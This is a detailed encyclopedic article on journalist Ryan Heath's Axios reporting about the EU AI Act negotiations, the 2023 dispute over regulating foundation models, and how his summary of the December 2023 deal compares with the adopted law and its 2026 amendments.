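# Ryan Heath's Axios coverage of the EU AI Act negotiations and the foundation model dispute

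## Who Ryan Heath is and how the AI Act was negotiated

Ryan Heath is an Australian journalist and former European Commission spokesperson who covered technology policy for the US news site Axios in 2023 and 2024. Those years included the final negotiations over the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after talks had stalled over foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Heath reported on the negotiations in short articles and newsletter items for mainly American readers.

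### Heath's career

Heath began writing for national newspapers in Australia in 1999, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. He later spent seven years as a speechwriter in the British civil service. In 2011 he joined the European Commission's spokespersons' service, where he worked for President José Manuel Barroso and Vice-President Neelie Kroes. Kroes was commissioner for the Digital Agenda, according to the profile of Heath in Project DisCo's *My Internet*, so Heath had spoken for the EU on technology before he reported on it.

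In 2015 Heath became the first writer of Brussels Playbook, the early-morning newsletter of Politico's new European operation. Longreads' *Brussels Playbook* (2015) described him getting up at 4.30 to finish the newsletter, which went to almost 40,000 people a month and a half after its launch. According to Concordia's *Ryan Heath* (2022), he left Brussels in mid-2019, almost two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Weber Shandwick's *Ryan Heath*, a later biography, places him in New York during his Axios years.

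Axios hired him in 2023 as global technology correspondent. He stayed just over a year, then became head of communications at Robin AI, a legal technology company, as Roush reported in *Heath of Axios departs for legal tech company Robin AI*. The last newsletter on Heath's Axios author page is dated 10 May 2024, so his coverage ends before the Act entered into force that August.

Heath, a former Commission spokesperson, had good sources in Brussels. In June 2023 he quoted Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, from inside the negotiating room. He showed little obvious sympathy for the Commission, despite having worked there. The same item opens with a joke about European leaders "doing what they do best: regulating".

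### The Axios format

Axios' house style uses very short paragraphs and bullets, most of them under stock labels such as "Why it matters", "Between the lines", "Yes, but" and "The bottom line". Heath's work appeared on the website and in two newsletters, first Login and later AI+, which he wrote with Ina Fried, another Axios technology reporter. One of them would greet the reader, and either of them or a colleague might have written the items below. Each edition opens with its length. The AI+ edition of 1 November 2023 was 1,312 words, "a 5-minute read", and the edition of 18 December 2023 was 1,079 words.

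In the December edition, Heath reported in an item of about 300 words that the AI Act was not finished. He named the four governments that would not sign off on the deal before seeing a final text, reported how France's digital minister was playing the deal down, and set out how long companies would have before different parts of the law applied.

The coverage omits mainly the legal detail and the argument behind it. Axios' *There's a big catch in the EU's landmark new AI law* (2023), published three days after the deal, covers the whole Act in roughly 500 words, including an aside on Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. It gives one nineteen-word bullet to foundation models, the subject that had held up the talks for weeks. The short format also leaves little room to explain who people are. In June Heath called Maydell "the Parliament's lead negotiator"; the December description, "one of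 the main negotiators", was more accurate.

### How the EU makes a law

Only the Commission can propose most EU laws. Its proposals go to the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect directly, and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments vote. Each body works out its own version of the text.

The Council is easily confused with the European Council, a separate body where heads of state and government meet to set the EU's general direction. Kaminski and Selbst warn readers about this in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*. Stanford HAI's *Analyzing the European Union AI Act* (2023) makes this mistake when it credits the European Council with adopting the governments' position on the Act.

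Once Parliament and Council have their positions, their negotiators meet the Commission in a trilogue, a closed negotiation over a common text. Kaminski and Selbst compare it to a bill going to conference in the US Congress, "except more complicated", because three bodies have to agree rather than two. In June 2023, Heath called it a "legislative reconciliation process" instead of a trilogue, which American readers could understand without explanation.

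A successful trilogue ends in a political agreement, which settles the substance of the law but may leave the exact legal wording unfinished. Officials and lawyers then write out the text, and translators put it into the EU's 24 official languages, which Heath noted takes weeks. Parliament and Council each hold a formal vote. The law enters into force twenty days after publication in the EU's Official Journal, but the duties in the AI Act begin to apply later, on several dates, as Privacy Laws and Business' *European Parliament adopts the AI Act* sets out.

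In December 2023 reporters and lobbyists were describing a law they could not yet read, which matters when judging the first news reports of the deal. Axios' *Industry groups wary of landmark EU AI Act* (2023) quoted trade associations that were attacking the Act without having seen the full text, and an EU official who said more detail on general-purpose AI was still to come.

### The Act's path to the final trilogue

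The Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 and its draft of the Act in April 2021, according to *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The Council settled its position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 according to Axios.

The first trilogue began that same night. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch*, called the timing extraordinary, and Heath reported that officials met until nearly midnight. Both attributed the hurry to political pressure, with parliamentary elections due in 2024. Heath added that AI guardrails were popular with voters and showed off the EU's global influence.

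Axios' *Europe is full steam ahead on tech policy* (2023), an August column, reported that negotiators still disagreed about generative AI, the definition of high-risk AI, biometric surveillance in public places, and how to implement and enforce the law, according to Dragoş Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament. By late November they were aiming to finish at a trilogue on 6 December, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported, but France, Germany and Italy were blocking the proposed rules for foundation models.

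The formal steps after the December deal lasted until the Act's final adoption in May 2024, according to *EU*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters. Parts of the law now bind companies, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to delay the rules for high-risk systems, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026).

### Four risk levels, and a technology that did not fit them

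The Commission's draft regulated uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses. City Journal's *Europe Blunders on AI* gives the usual names of the four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, where authorities or companies rate how trustworthy or compliant people are. A system that decides whom to hire is high-risk, and its provider must meet safety and documentation requirements before selling it. A customer-service chatbot is limited-risk, so its operator mainly has to make clear that the customer is talking to a machine. *The EU AI Act*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that this duty doesn't apply to a tool that only forwards customers' emails to the right department. Such a tool is minimal-risk.

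Kaminski and Selbst count only three levels, which they compare to a traffic light: banned, regulated, and everything else. This differs only in presentation, since they combine limited and minimal risk. Either way, the heavy duties were meant for a minority of products. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, and used this estimate to answer critics who feared that the Act would stifle a young market.

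The drafters based the rules for high-risk systems on EU product-safety law, which also covers toys and lifts. A provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the legal requirements, and may then sell it anywhere in the EU. This works when somebody builds a system for a known purpose and somebody else uses it for that purpose. A regulator can then look up a purpose such as "recruitment" on a list and see which duties apply.

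A foundation model has no such purpose. It is a large AI model trained on broad data that other people can adapt to many uses. CSET (2023), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes such models as "broadly capable". The same model can draft a birthday poem in one product and rank job applicants in another. Under a scheme based only on uses, the poem is harmless and the ranking is high-risk, but the model itself has no risk level. The duties would then fall on the company that built the recruitment tool, which may know little about how somebody else trained the model. The final law closes part of this gap by making developers pass information on to the companies that build on their models. It uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for what most people in 2023 called foundation models, as Fortune (2024) pointed out.

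OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission's draft. Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* says the chatbot "blindsided EU policymakers". The draft did not mention the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers and their aides were soon calling and texting one another about how to fill the gap. Parliament added a new article in its June 2023 version. Meyer wrote that it would have required providers of foundation models to assess their systems for effects on fundamental rights, health and safety, the environment and democracy, and to deal with any problems before release. They would also have had to label what the models generated and publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. Heath wrote that the EU had "patched" its law at the last minute.

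A day after Parliament adopted the new requirements, researchers at CRFM published a study that scored ten leading models against twelve requirements, out of a possible 48 points. Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) reported the results. BLOOM, an open model from the company Hugging Face, came first with 36. ChatGPT scored in the middle, Anthropic's model scored 7, and the German company Aleph Alpha's scored 5. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers, was most worried that developers often did not disclose how well their safety measures worked, so outsiders could not tell how risky some models were.

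The article attributes the twelve requirements to "the draft EU law", but they came from Parliament's version, and the Council had not accepted them. Readers could easily have concluded that the companies were failing nearly final rules, when the rules for foundation models were among the least settled parts of the Act. The August column partly corrected this by quoting Daniel Zhang of Stanford, who said that negotiators were still debating Parliament's draft in the trilogue and that the study showed that compliance was feasible.

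### Which articles are Heath's

Axios' web pages often lack bylines, so the evidence that Heath wrote a piece usually comes from elsewhere. The evidence is firm for the 8 May 2023 article on Chinese, American and European regulation, which that day's Axios Login credits to him, and for the 1 November 2023 lead item on President Biden's executive order, which also names him. The August column names Heath as the reporter of the 22 June story on the Stanford study. The 15 June Europe item is almost certainly his, because that day's Login opens with "Hi, it's Ryan", credits its lead story to Fried and puts no other name on the Europe item. The same is largely true of the 18 December AI Act item, which ran in an edition that Heath also signed. The evidence for the 11 December article on the deal is a column that Axios published the same day, which credits Heath and repeats the article's wording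 about a "36-hour negotiating marathon".

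## The dispute over regulating foundation models

### Spain's tiered approach

Parliament's version of the AI Act put duties on every foundation model. The Council thought this too broad, and in autumn 2023 negotiators turned to a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier duties for the most powerful.

After a trilogue on 24 October, a deal on these lines looked close. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes how Parliament gave up its demand for uniform rules. Spain, which chaired the Council, then wrote the tiers into a draft dated 5 November. All providers would have to document what their models could and could not do, and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks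 (the large-scale harm they might cause) and undergo audits.

The draft left open which models counted as the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to decide this within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Parliament thought the decision too important to delegate and wanted it in the Act.

### France, Germany and Italy object

On 9 November the Council's telecommunications working party, a committee of national officials, discussed the draft. France and Germany, with Italy's support, opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators soon walked out of a meeting two hours early. Kohn and van Neerven place the walkout at the working party, but that is a Council body, and Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, remembered leaving on Friday, 10 November. In *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, published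 by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zenner said he would have given the Act a "maybe 0% or 10%" chance that day. By the following Wednesday he again thought the chances were even.

This was a reversal for France. It had proposed rules for general-purpose AI while it chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. Neither ChatGPT nor Mistral, the Paris start-up that French ministers were now defending, existed at that point.

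Spain could hardly ignore the three governments. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that they could form a blocking minority in the Council. They needed one more country, since EU rules require at least four governments to block a law, but the three represented nearly half of the EU's population, well above the 35% that the rules also require.

On 18 November the governments of Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in a non-paper, an informal document that governments use to present a position in EU negotiations. They called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish a technical sheet on each model, covering its intended uses and the results of studies on bias, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that the three governments took this position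 because they saw the risks in how people applied AI and not in the technology itself. The Commission's original draft was based on the same principle.

France, Germany and Italy proposed no sanctions at first. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), they would consider sanctions only after systematic breaches of the codes and a formal study of what had gone wrong. Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it. He slightly overstated the point, because the governments' non-paper allowed later penalties, but a developer that ignored the code would have risked little for years.

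### Parliament refuses

An anonymous Parliament official told Euractiv that the non-paper was "a declaration of war". Voss wrote publicly that Parliament could not accept it. He said even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, had told TIME a few days earlier that the Council seemed to want "basically nothing for the smaller models".

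The Commission tried to mediate with a new text on 19 November. It kept two tiers and replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All providers would document their models. Providers of models that posed a systemic risk would face some extra monitoring and a non-binding code of practice. The Commission proposed to measure that risk at first by computing power. The text did not mention sanctions. MEPs discussed it with the Commission and the Council on 21 November, and two officials who were present told TIME that further talks would probably start from it.

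Six days later the two sides were still stuck. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's negotiators would accept a code of conduct only alongside binding duties on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for the riskiest models. Spain, speaking for the Council, replied that it would not go beyond codes, rejecting much of what it had itself drafted three weeks earlier. At the start of December, six sources told Reuters that foundation models had become the main hurdle in the talks (Mukherjee, Foo and Coulter, 2023, *EU countries thrash out their position on foundation models*).

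### The companies' case

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made the clearest argument against the tiers. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, he compared a foundation model to an engine and to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language. He argued that a language model is just a more abstract tool for programming computers, so the law should regulate what people build with it.

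Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German company Aleph Alpha, took the same view. He told a panel in October that he would regulate use cases but "foundational technology not at all". Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, argued on the same panel that a very large company could afford to comply with heavy rules, while a company like Aleph Alpha might struggle.

Both companies had good access to their governments. Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022, was a shareholder in Mistral. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office in summer 2023 with O in charge of EU relations. In June 2023 he helped organize an open letter in which more than 150 executives attacked Parliament's text, and in October he warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral. He and Mensch also sat on the committee that advised the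 French government on generative AI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objected publicly that former ministers should not lobby on their old portfolios.

Meyer (2023) noted in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that Aleph Alpha had money from the software company SAP and the engineering group Bosch. Habeck appeared at the press conference where the company announced $500 million in funding. The German state of Baden-Württemberg was already using its technology in public administration, and the federal digital minister hoped to do the same. German politicians were therefore defending a public-sector supplier as well as a national champion.

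It is harder to establish how far the lobbying decided government policy. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, concluded that the two start-ups made the difference. The timing and the personal connections fit that account. But the governments were also open about their motive. Germany's spokesperson in Brussels told TIME that early regulation would hold back the companies at the forefront of the technology. This is an ordinary industrial policy argument, and ministers could have reached it without O's help.

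The largest American developers wanted much the same outcome. Google (2023) opposed tiers in a paper it circulated in October, arguing that a model's size or popularity does not predict its risk. It asked for duties to apply only when someone deployed a model for a high-risk use. Mensch presented the same policy as Europe's only defence against "US regulatory capture".

### The replies

The main reply was that any work developers did not do would fall to those using their models. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model can neither inspect nor remove a bias that comes from the model's training data. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued that the non-paper would leave such companies with most of the burden and give developers little reason to build in better safeguards. It cited the European Digital SME Alliance, which had raised the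 same concern on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. Bareis made a similar point about public agencies, covering liability as well as compliance costs.

This is a stronger reply to Habeck than to Mensch, because it shows that exempting Aleph Alpha would have shifted costs onto even smaller businesses. Mensch could reply that customers can demand documentation by contract, but a small firm buying from OpenAI has little bargaining power.

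The institute also disputed the comparison with ordinary tools. OpenAI sells access to its models, so they are already products, and few other products can give a buyer instructions for making malware or weapons. Mensch's analogy is weakest for people who cannot program, because a C compiler is useless to them but a capable language model may not be.

One answer to Mistral and Aleph Alpha was that the tiered approach put its heavy obligations on the leading developers, most of them American. Spain's draft would have spared smaller European companies the audits and risk assessments, at least until they caught up.

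### The compromise and its threshold

The final trilogue opened at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December. By the time negotiators broke off at 1pm the next day, they had settled the rules for foundation models, according to Agence Europe. They agreed on two binding tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish a detailed summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and secure them, test them against deliberate attack, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Codes of practice, earlier proposed as a substitute for binding duties, became a way to comply with them.

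Open-source models, whose developers release them for others to use and modify, got lighter treatment unless they posed a systemic risk or were part of a high-risk product. A leaked draft of this exemption reached Reuters on 7 December. Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo noted that both Mistral and Aleph Alpha worked in open source.

Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed. That was true on the central question, because the deal regulated foundation models by law instead of relying on the self-regulation the three governments wanted. But Parliament's June text had put substantial duties on all foundation models, and the deal applied the most demanding duties to only a handful.

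The dividing line is 10^25 operations. Agence Europe described this as a measure of computing speed, which is a mistake: the threshold counts all the arithmetic that a developer's computers perform while training a model, however long they take. A common rule of thumb gives a rough figure:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter.

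Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twelfth of the threshold. A model of the same size would need nearly 24 trillion tokens to reach it. A start-up could therefore build a fairly large model by 2023 standards and stay in the light tier.

The companies still had some reason to worry. Nobody had agreed on the threshold when they were lobbying in November, and a company that hoped to compete with OpenAI would expect to cross it eventually. Google also had a point about size. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) described how Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released around the day of the deal, matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on many tests although it was much smaller. Computing power is easy to measure, but it only roughly indicates what a model can do.

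### Heath's account of the dispute

The surviving articles do not show how Heath covered the deadlock. The AI+ newsletters of 9, 15 and 16 November do not mention it, but the first went out before the news broke and all three predate the non-paper. Heath was also travelling from San Francisco to a conference in Lisbon and then to London. The newsletter came out most weekdays, so three editions are too few to show that he ignored the story.

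Heath's judgement of the dispute appears in the article of 11 December. Axios wrote that the "main dividing line" in the negotiations was between governments that demanded national security exemptions and parliamentarians who defended civil liberties. The article covered foundation models only in the bullet about training data. Axios did not report there that the deal had two tiers, or that three governments had spent a month trying to keep binding rules for the models out of the law.

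Heath's description is accurate for the last day of talks. Negotiators returned at 9am on Friday 8 December and argued until nearly midnight, mostly about banned uses, facial recognition and exemptions for police and security forces. The Washington Post's report, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, named foundation models and security as the two most controversial subjects and called security the most contentious. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* also reports that negotiators had agreed terms for the models by early Thursday and that law enforcement was holding up the rest.

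However, Heath's sentence covered the negotiations as a whole, and it is hard to defend for the weeks before 6 December. In mid-November, Dragoş Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, listed law enforcement among three sticking points but called foundation models the "most difficult". Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv, agreed in Tech Policy Press' *Europe Advances its AI Act* that the Act had come very close to failing over the models. Negotiators resolved the security dispute last, and it was perhaps the most bitter, but the dispute over foundation models came closer to defeating the law. American readers had particular reason to hear about that dispute, since the heavy tier would apply mainly to American companies.

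Axios did mention the tiers that day, in a column that its newsletter for paying Pro subscribers attributes to Ashley Gold (Axios, 2023). Gold quoted Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade group, who feared that a "two-tier approach to foundation models" would create legal uncertainty. She did not explain what the tiers were or who had fought over them, so the complaint would have meant little to readers who had not followed the talks.

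### Four governments hold out

Heath returned to the subject a week later with Axios' *EU isn't done with its AI Act yet*, which also ran as an item in AI+. National governments had met on Friday 15 December to hear how the talks had ended. The German, French, Italian and Polish governments refused to approve the deal before they had seen its final wording. Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister, called the agreement merely a "step" and promised to keep negotiating for innovators and national security.

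This usefully corrected the idea that the EU had finished its law, and it showed that the losers of the foundation model dispute had not given up. Heath could have said more about the number of governments involved. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments, and these four had more than enough population to do it. Poland gave the three governments that wrote the non-paper the fourth vote they had lacked in November.

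On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 governments approved the final text, with both tiers and the threshold still in it. Agence Europe had expected approval in January, and Heath's item had said the final text would come in early February. Parliament approved the text on 13 March.

### What became of Mistral and Aleph Alpha

The deal did not visibly harm Mistral. The following Monday, the 22-person company announced that it had raised $415 million at a valuation of about $2 billion, according to VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed, but Mistral parties on*. By January 2025, it was the only European start-up that could plausibly claim to compete with OpenAI and Google, in the view of Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025).

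Aleph Alpha gave up its ambitions in large language models in September 2024 and turned to consulting for other businesses, according to a Fortune (2025) account of how much capital such models require. The Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply, so complying with them cannot have stopped the company, although investors may have taken the coming rules into account.

In 2025 both companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the binding duties they had lobbied against. In April 2026 Aleph Alpha announced a partnership with the Canadian developer Cohere. Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026) placed the partnership among efforts by countries such as Germany and Canada to build alternatives to American and Chinese AI.

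## What Heath reported about the December 2023 deal, checked against the law

Heath wrote his 11 December 2023 Axios article before the text of the deal was public, so he had to rely on what officials said about it. He quoted Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, who called the law "a launchpad for EU startups and researchers" in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023).

Most of Heath's summary matches the regulation the EU adopted in 2024. The main problems are in his accounts of police facial recognition, the military exemption and the dates.

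### What the deal contained

The table compares Heath's wording with that week's announcements and the adopted law. The main announcements were two press releases, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Nathalie Smuha, a law professor at KU Leuven, summarizes the adopted law in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

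| Subject | Heath, 11 December 2023 | Official announcements | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face scraping | Ban on "bulk scraping of facial images" | Ban on untargeted scraping to create facial recognition databases | As announced |
| Emotion recognition | Ban on most systems at work and in education, with safety exceptions | Ban at work and in education | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons |
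| Social scoring | Ban on rating citizens' compliance or trustworthiness | Ban on scoring by governments or companies | Ban where a score leads to unfair or unrelated penalties |
| Police facial recognition | A "handful of acceptable uses", such as identifying victims | Live use in public places only to find victims, prevent terrorism or find suspects in serious crimes | Broadly as announced |
| Training data | Developers "submit" detailed summaries | Developers disseminate detailed summaries | Developers publish summaries |
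| Manipulated media | Operators tell users | Labels for deepfakes and other AI content, plus machine-readable marks | As announced, with exceptions |
| Fines | 1.5% to 7% of global sales | Up to 7%, 3% or 1.5%, depending on the breach | Up to 7%, 3% or 1% |
| Military use | Exemption from "some aspects" of the law | Exemption for exclusively military or defence systems | Full exemption for exclusively military, defence or national security systems |

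Heath's account of the bans is good for its length. "Bulk scraping of facial images" is a little too broad, because Article 5 of the Act covers only AI systems that use scraped images to create or expand facial recognition databases. It doesn't cover a company that scrapes photographs to train an image generator, though other laws may.

Heath was right that the emotion recognition ban had exceptions, which Parliament's press release left out. But his example, a system that detects a driver falling asleep, needs no exception, because the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act) treat fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. The ban also has a gap that Heath did not mention. Iverna McGowan of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Ashley Gold for that day's Axios column that the ban did not seem to cover migration.

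Heath's sentence on police is misleading because its only examples were the "identification of victims of terrorism, human trafficking and kidnapping". According to the European Parliament, police could also use live facial recognition to prevent terrorism and to look for people suspected of crimes including terrorism, murder, armed robbery and environmental crime. A court would have to authorize the search in advance. The negotiators allowed searches of recorded footage only if they targeted people convicted or suspected of serious crimes.

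Heath left out suspects, which made the deal sound much milder than it was. He ended with Amnesty International's accusation that the EU was authorizing "dystopian digital surveillance", but a reader who knew only about kidnapping victims would have struggled to see why Amnesty objected.

Heath also understated the military exemption. He wrote that governments, led by France, had won exemptions from "some aspects of the law". Digital Policy Alert's *Reached Council and Parliament agreement on AI Act including service access restrictions* describes the December deal as exempting systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes from the whole law. Article 2 of the adopted Act adds national security and applies the exemption regardless of who runs the system, so it can cover a private contractor. Because the exemption is limited to exclusive use for these purposes, the Act still applies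 when a police force uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement.

Heath wrongly reported that providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, would have to carry out human rights impact assessments. As Smuha explains, this duty falls on some of the organizations that use the systems, such as public authorities and firms that assess people's credit or set their insurance prices. Heath correctly reported that providers have to register their systems in an EU database.

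"Submit" suggests that developers file their training data summaries confidentially with a regulator, but they have to publish them, so authors and publishers can read them too. "Manipulated media" is too narrow, because the labelling rules also cover ordinary AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Providers must mark such output so that software can detect it. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real*, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would put an invisible watermark in their text to comply.

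### The fines

Heath's figures of 1.5% and 7% were correct in December 2023. Each was the maximum fine for a different kind of breach, though his phrase "ranging from 1.5% to 7%" could suggest that 1.5% was a minimum. The highest maximum applies to banned uses, the lowest to giving authorities incorrect information, and one in between to most other breaches.

The Act's lowest cap on fines, which applies to supplying incorrect information, fell from 1.5% to 1% of annual sales before the Act became law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the adopted Article 99, which contains the 1% figure, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows that the figure stayed the same after EU legislators amended the Act in 2026. For a company with annual sales of €10 billion, the change cut the largest possible fine from €150 million to €100 million.

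Heath left out the fixed sums that accompany the percentages: €35 million, €15 million and €7.5 million. The maximum fine is normally the higher of the two figures. For banned uses, 7% of sales exceeds €35 million only if a company sells more than €500 million a year. Below that, the maximum is €35 million, except for small and medium-sized companies, which get the lower figure.

The 7% ceiling also doesn't apply to breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can instead fine providers of these models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

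### "Finalized"

Heath wrote that the EU had "finalized" the Act after a 36-hour negotiating marathon. The length is about right. Breton counted 37 hours, roughly the combined length of the two sessions of 6–7 and 8 December, excluding the break of most of a day between them.

Heath's word "finalized" was wrong. Parliament called the deal a "provisional agreement" that it and the Council still had to adopt. Gold also used "finalized" in her column, but she quoted an EU official who said technical details were still being worked out. Officials had encouraged the impression that the law was finished. Breton's statement, for example, was subtitled "The European AI Act is here!"

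A week later, Heath told readers to expect the final text in early February but did not mention that he had called the law finalized. He also wrote that the deal had "confirmed the regulation will come into force", although Germany, France, Italy and Poland were still withholding their approval.

The Council of the EU added the final compromise text to its press release on 2 February 2024, according to the copy of its *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) on the website of CISAC, a confederation of authors' societies. Two parliamentary committees approved the text on 13 February, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) shows a further legal and linguistic check in April. The Council adopted the Act on 21 May, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online. The lowest fine changed after December, so the remaining work involved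 more than translation.

### The "legal void"

The "big catch" in Heath's headline was that the EU was "stuck in a legal void until 2025, when the rules come into force".

There was no literal void, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, had applied since 2018 and covers AI systems that process personal data. Barichella noted in *Regulating artificial intelligence at the EU level* (2023) that Italian regulators temporarily blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023 because they suspected that it collected users' data unlawfully. The block came eight months before Heath's article.

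Technology companies were also subject to other EU laws. Later in the same article, Heath reported that the Commission was watching Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI under competition rules. His 18 December newsletter, Axios' *AI's road to reality* (2023), opened with news of an EU investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms.

Heath could accurately have written that the EU had a gap in its AI-specific rules. The GDPR protects personal data, but it doesn't require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or to give technical documentation to companies that build on it. The AI Act's rules on these matters did not yet apply.

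Heath added that the EU would urge companies to follow the rules voluntarily in the meantime, with no penalties if they did not. He was describing the AI Pact without naming it. The Commission had launched it in November 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission calls on industry to commit to the AI Pact*. Companies would promise to carry out some of the Act's main duties before the legal deadlines. In May 2024 the Commission published more details and asked them to prioritize measures against the misuse of AI before that year's European elections.

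The European Commission describes the Pact as having two parts. One is a network where any interested organization can exchange advice on how to comply, and the other is a set of pledges by companies. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the political agreement* that around 100 companies had expressed interest. Expressing interest commits a company to nothing, so the figure is little evidence of how many were changing what they did. Heath was right to stress the lack of penalties.

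### When the rules apply

The phrase "when the rules come into force" confuses the law's entry into force, on 1 August 2024, with the later dates when its rules apply. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024) lists those later dates.

In its press release, the Commission had said that most of the Act would apply two years after entry into force, the bans after six months and the rules for general-purpose models after twelve. Formal adoption was expected in spring 2024, so most of the Act could not apply before 2026. Heath's date of 2025 proved right for the bans and the rules on general-purpose models, but not for the rules on high-risk systems or labels.

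His item of 18 December was much better. Maydell gave him separate delays for three groups of rules:

| Rules | Maydell's delay | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 6 months | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | Not mentioned | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 24 months | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
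| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 36 months | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

All three of Maydell's figures match the adopted Act. Heath counted them from the law's final approval, but they run from its entry into force, which came more than two months later. Maydell also confused the terms, saying in the web version of the Axios item that "the entry into force will vary gradually". The newsletter version omitted this quotation and referred to "enforcement delays".

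Heath's report left out the twelve-month deadline for general-purpose models, which the Commission had published nine days earlier. This was probably the most important date in the timetable for American developers such as OpenAI and Google.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Legislators said this was mainly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. Maydell's periods of 24 and 36 months are now 40 and 48 months, counted from August 2024.

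The same law gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

### Enforcement since 2025

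The term "enforcement delays" was also too optimistic, because the power to enforce a rule often took effect later than the rule. The bans applied from February 2025, but the Act's chapter on penalties did not apply until that August. Even then, the authorities lacked many of the powers they needed to investigate. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* traces this to Article 113, which sets early dates for some chapters. The chapter containing most of the investigative powers had no early date, so it did not apply until August 2026.

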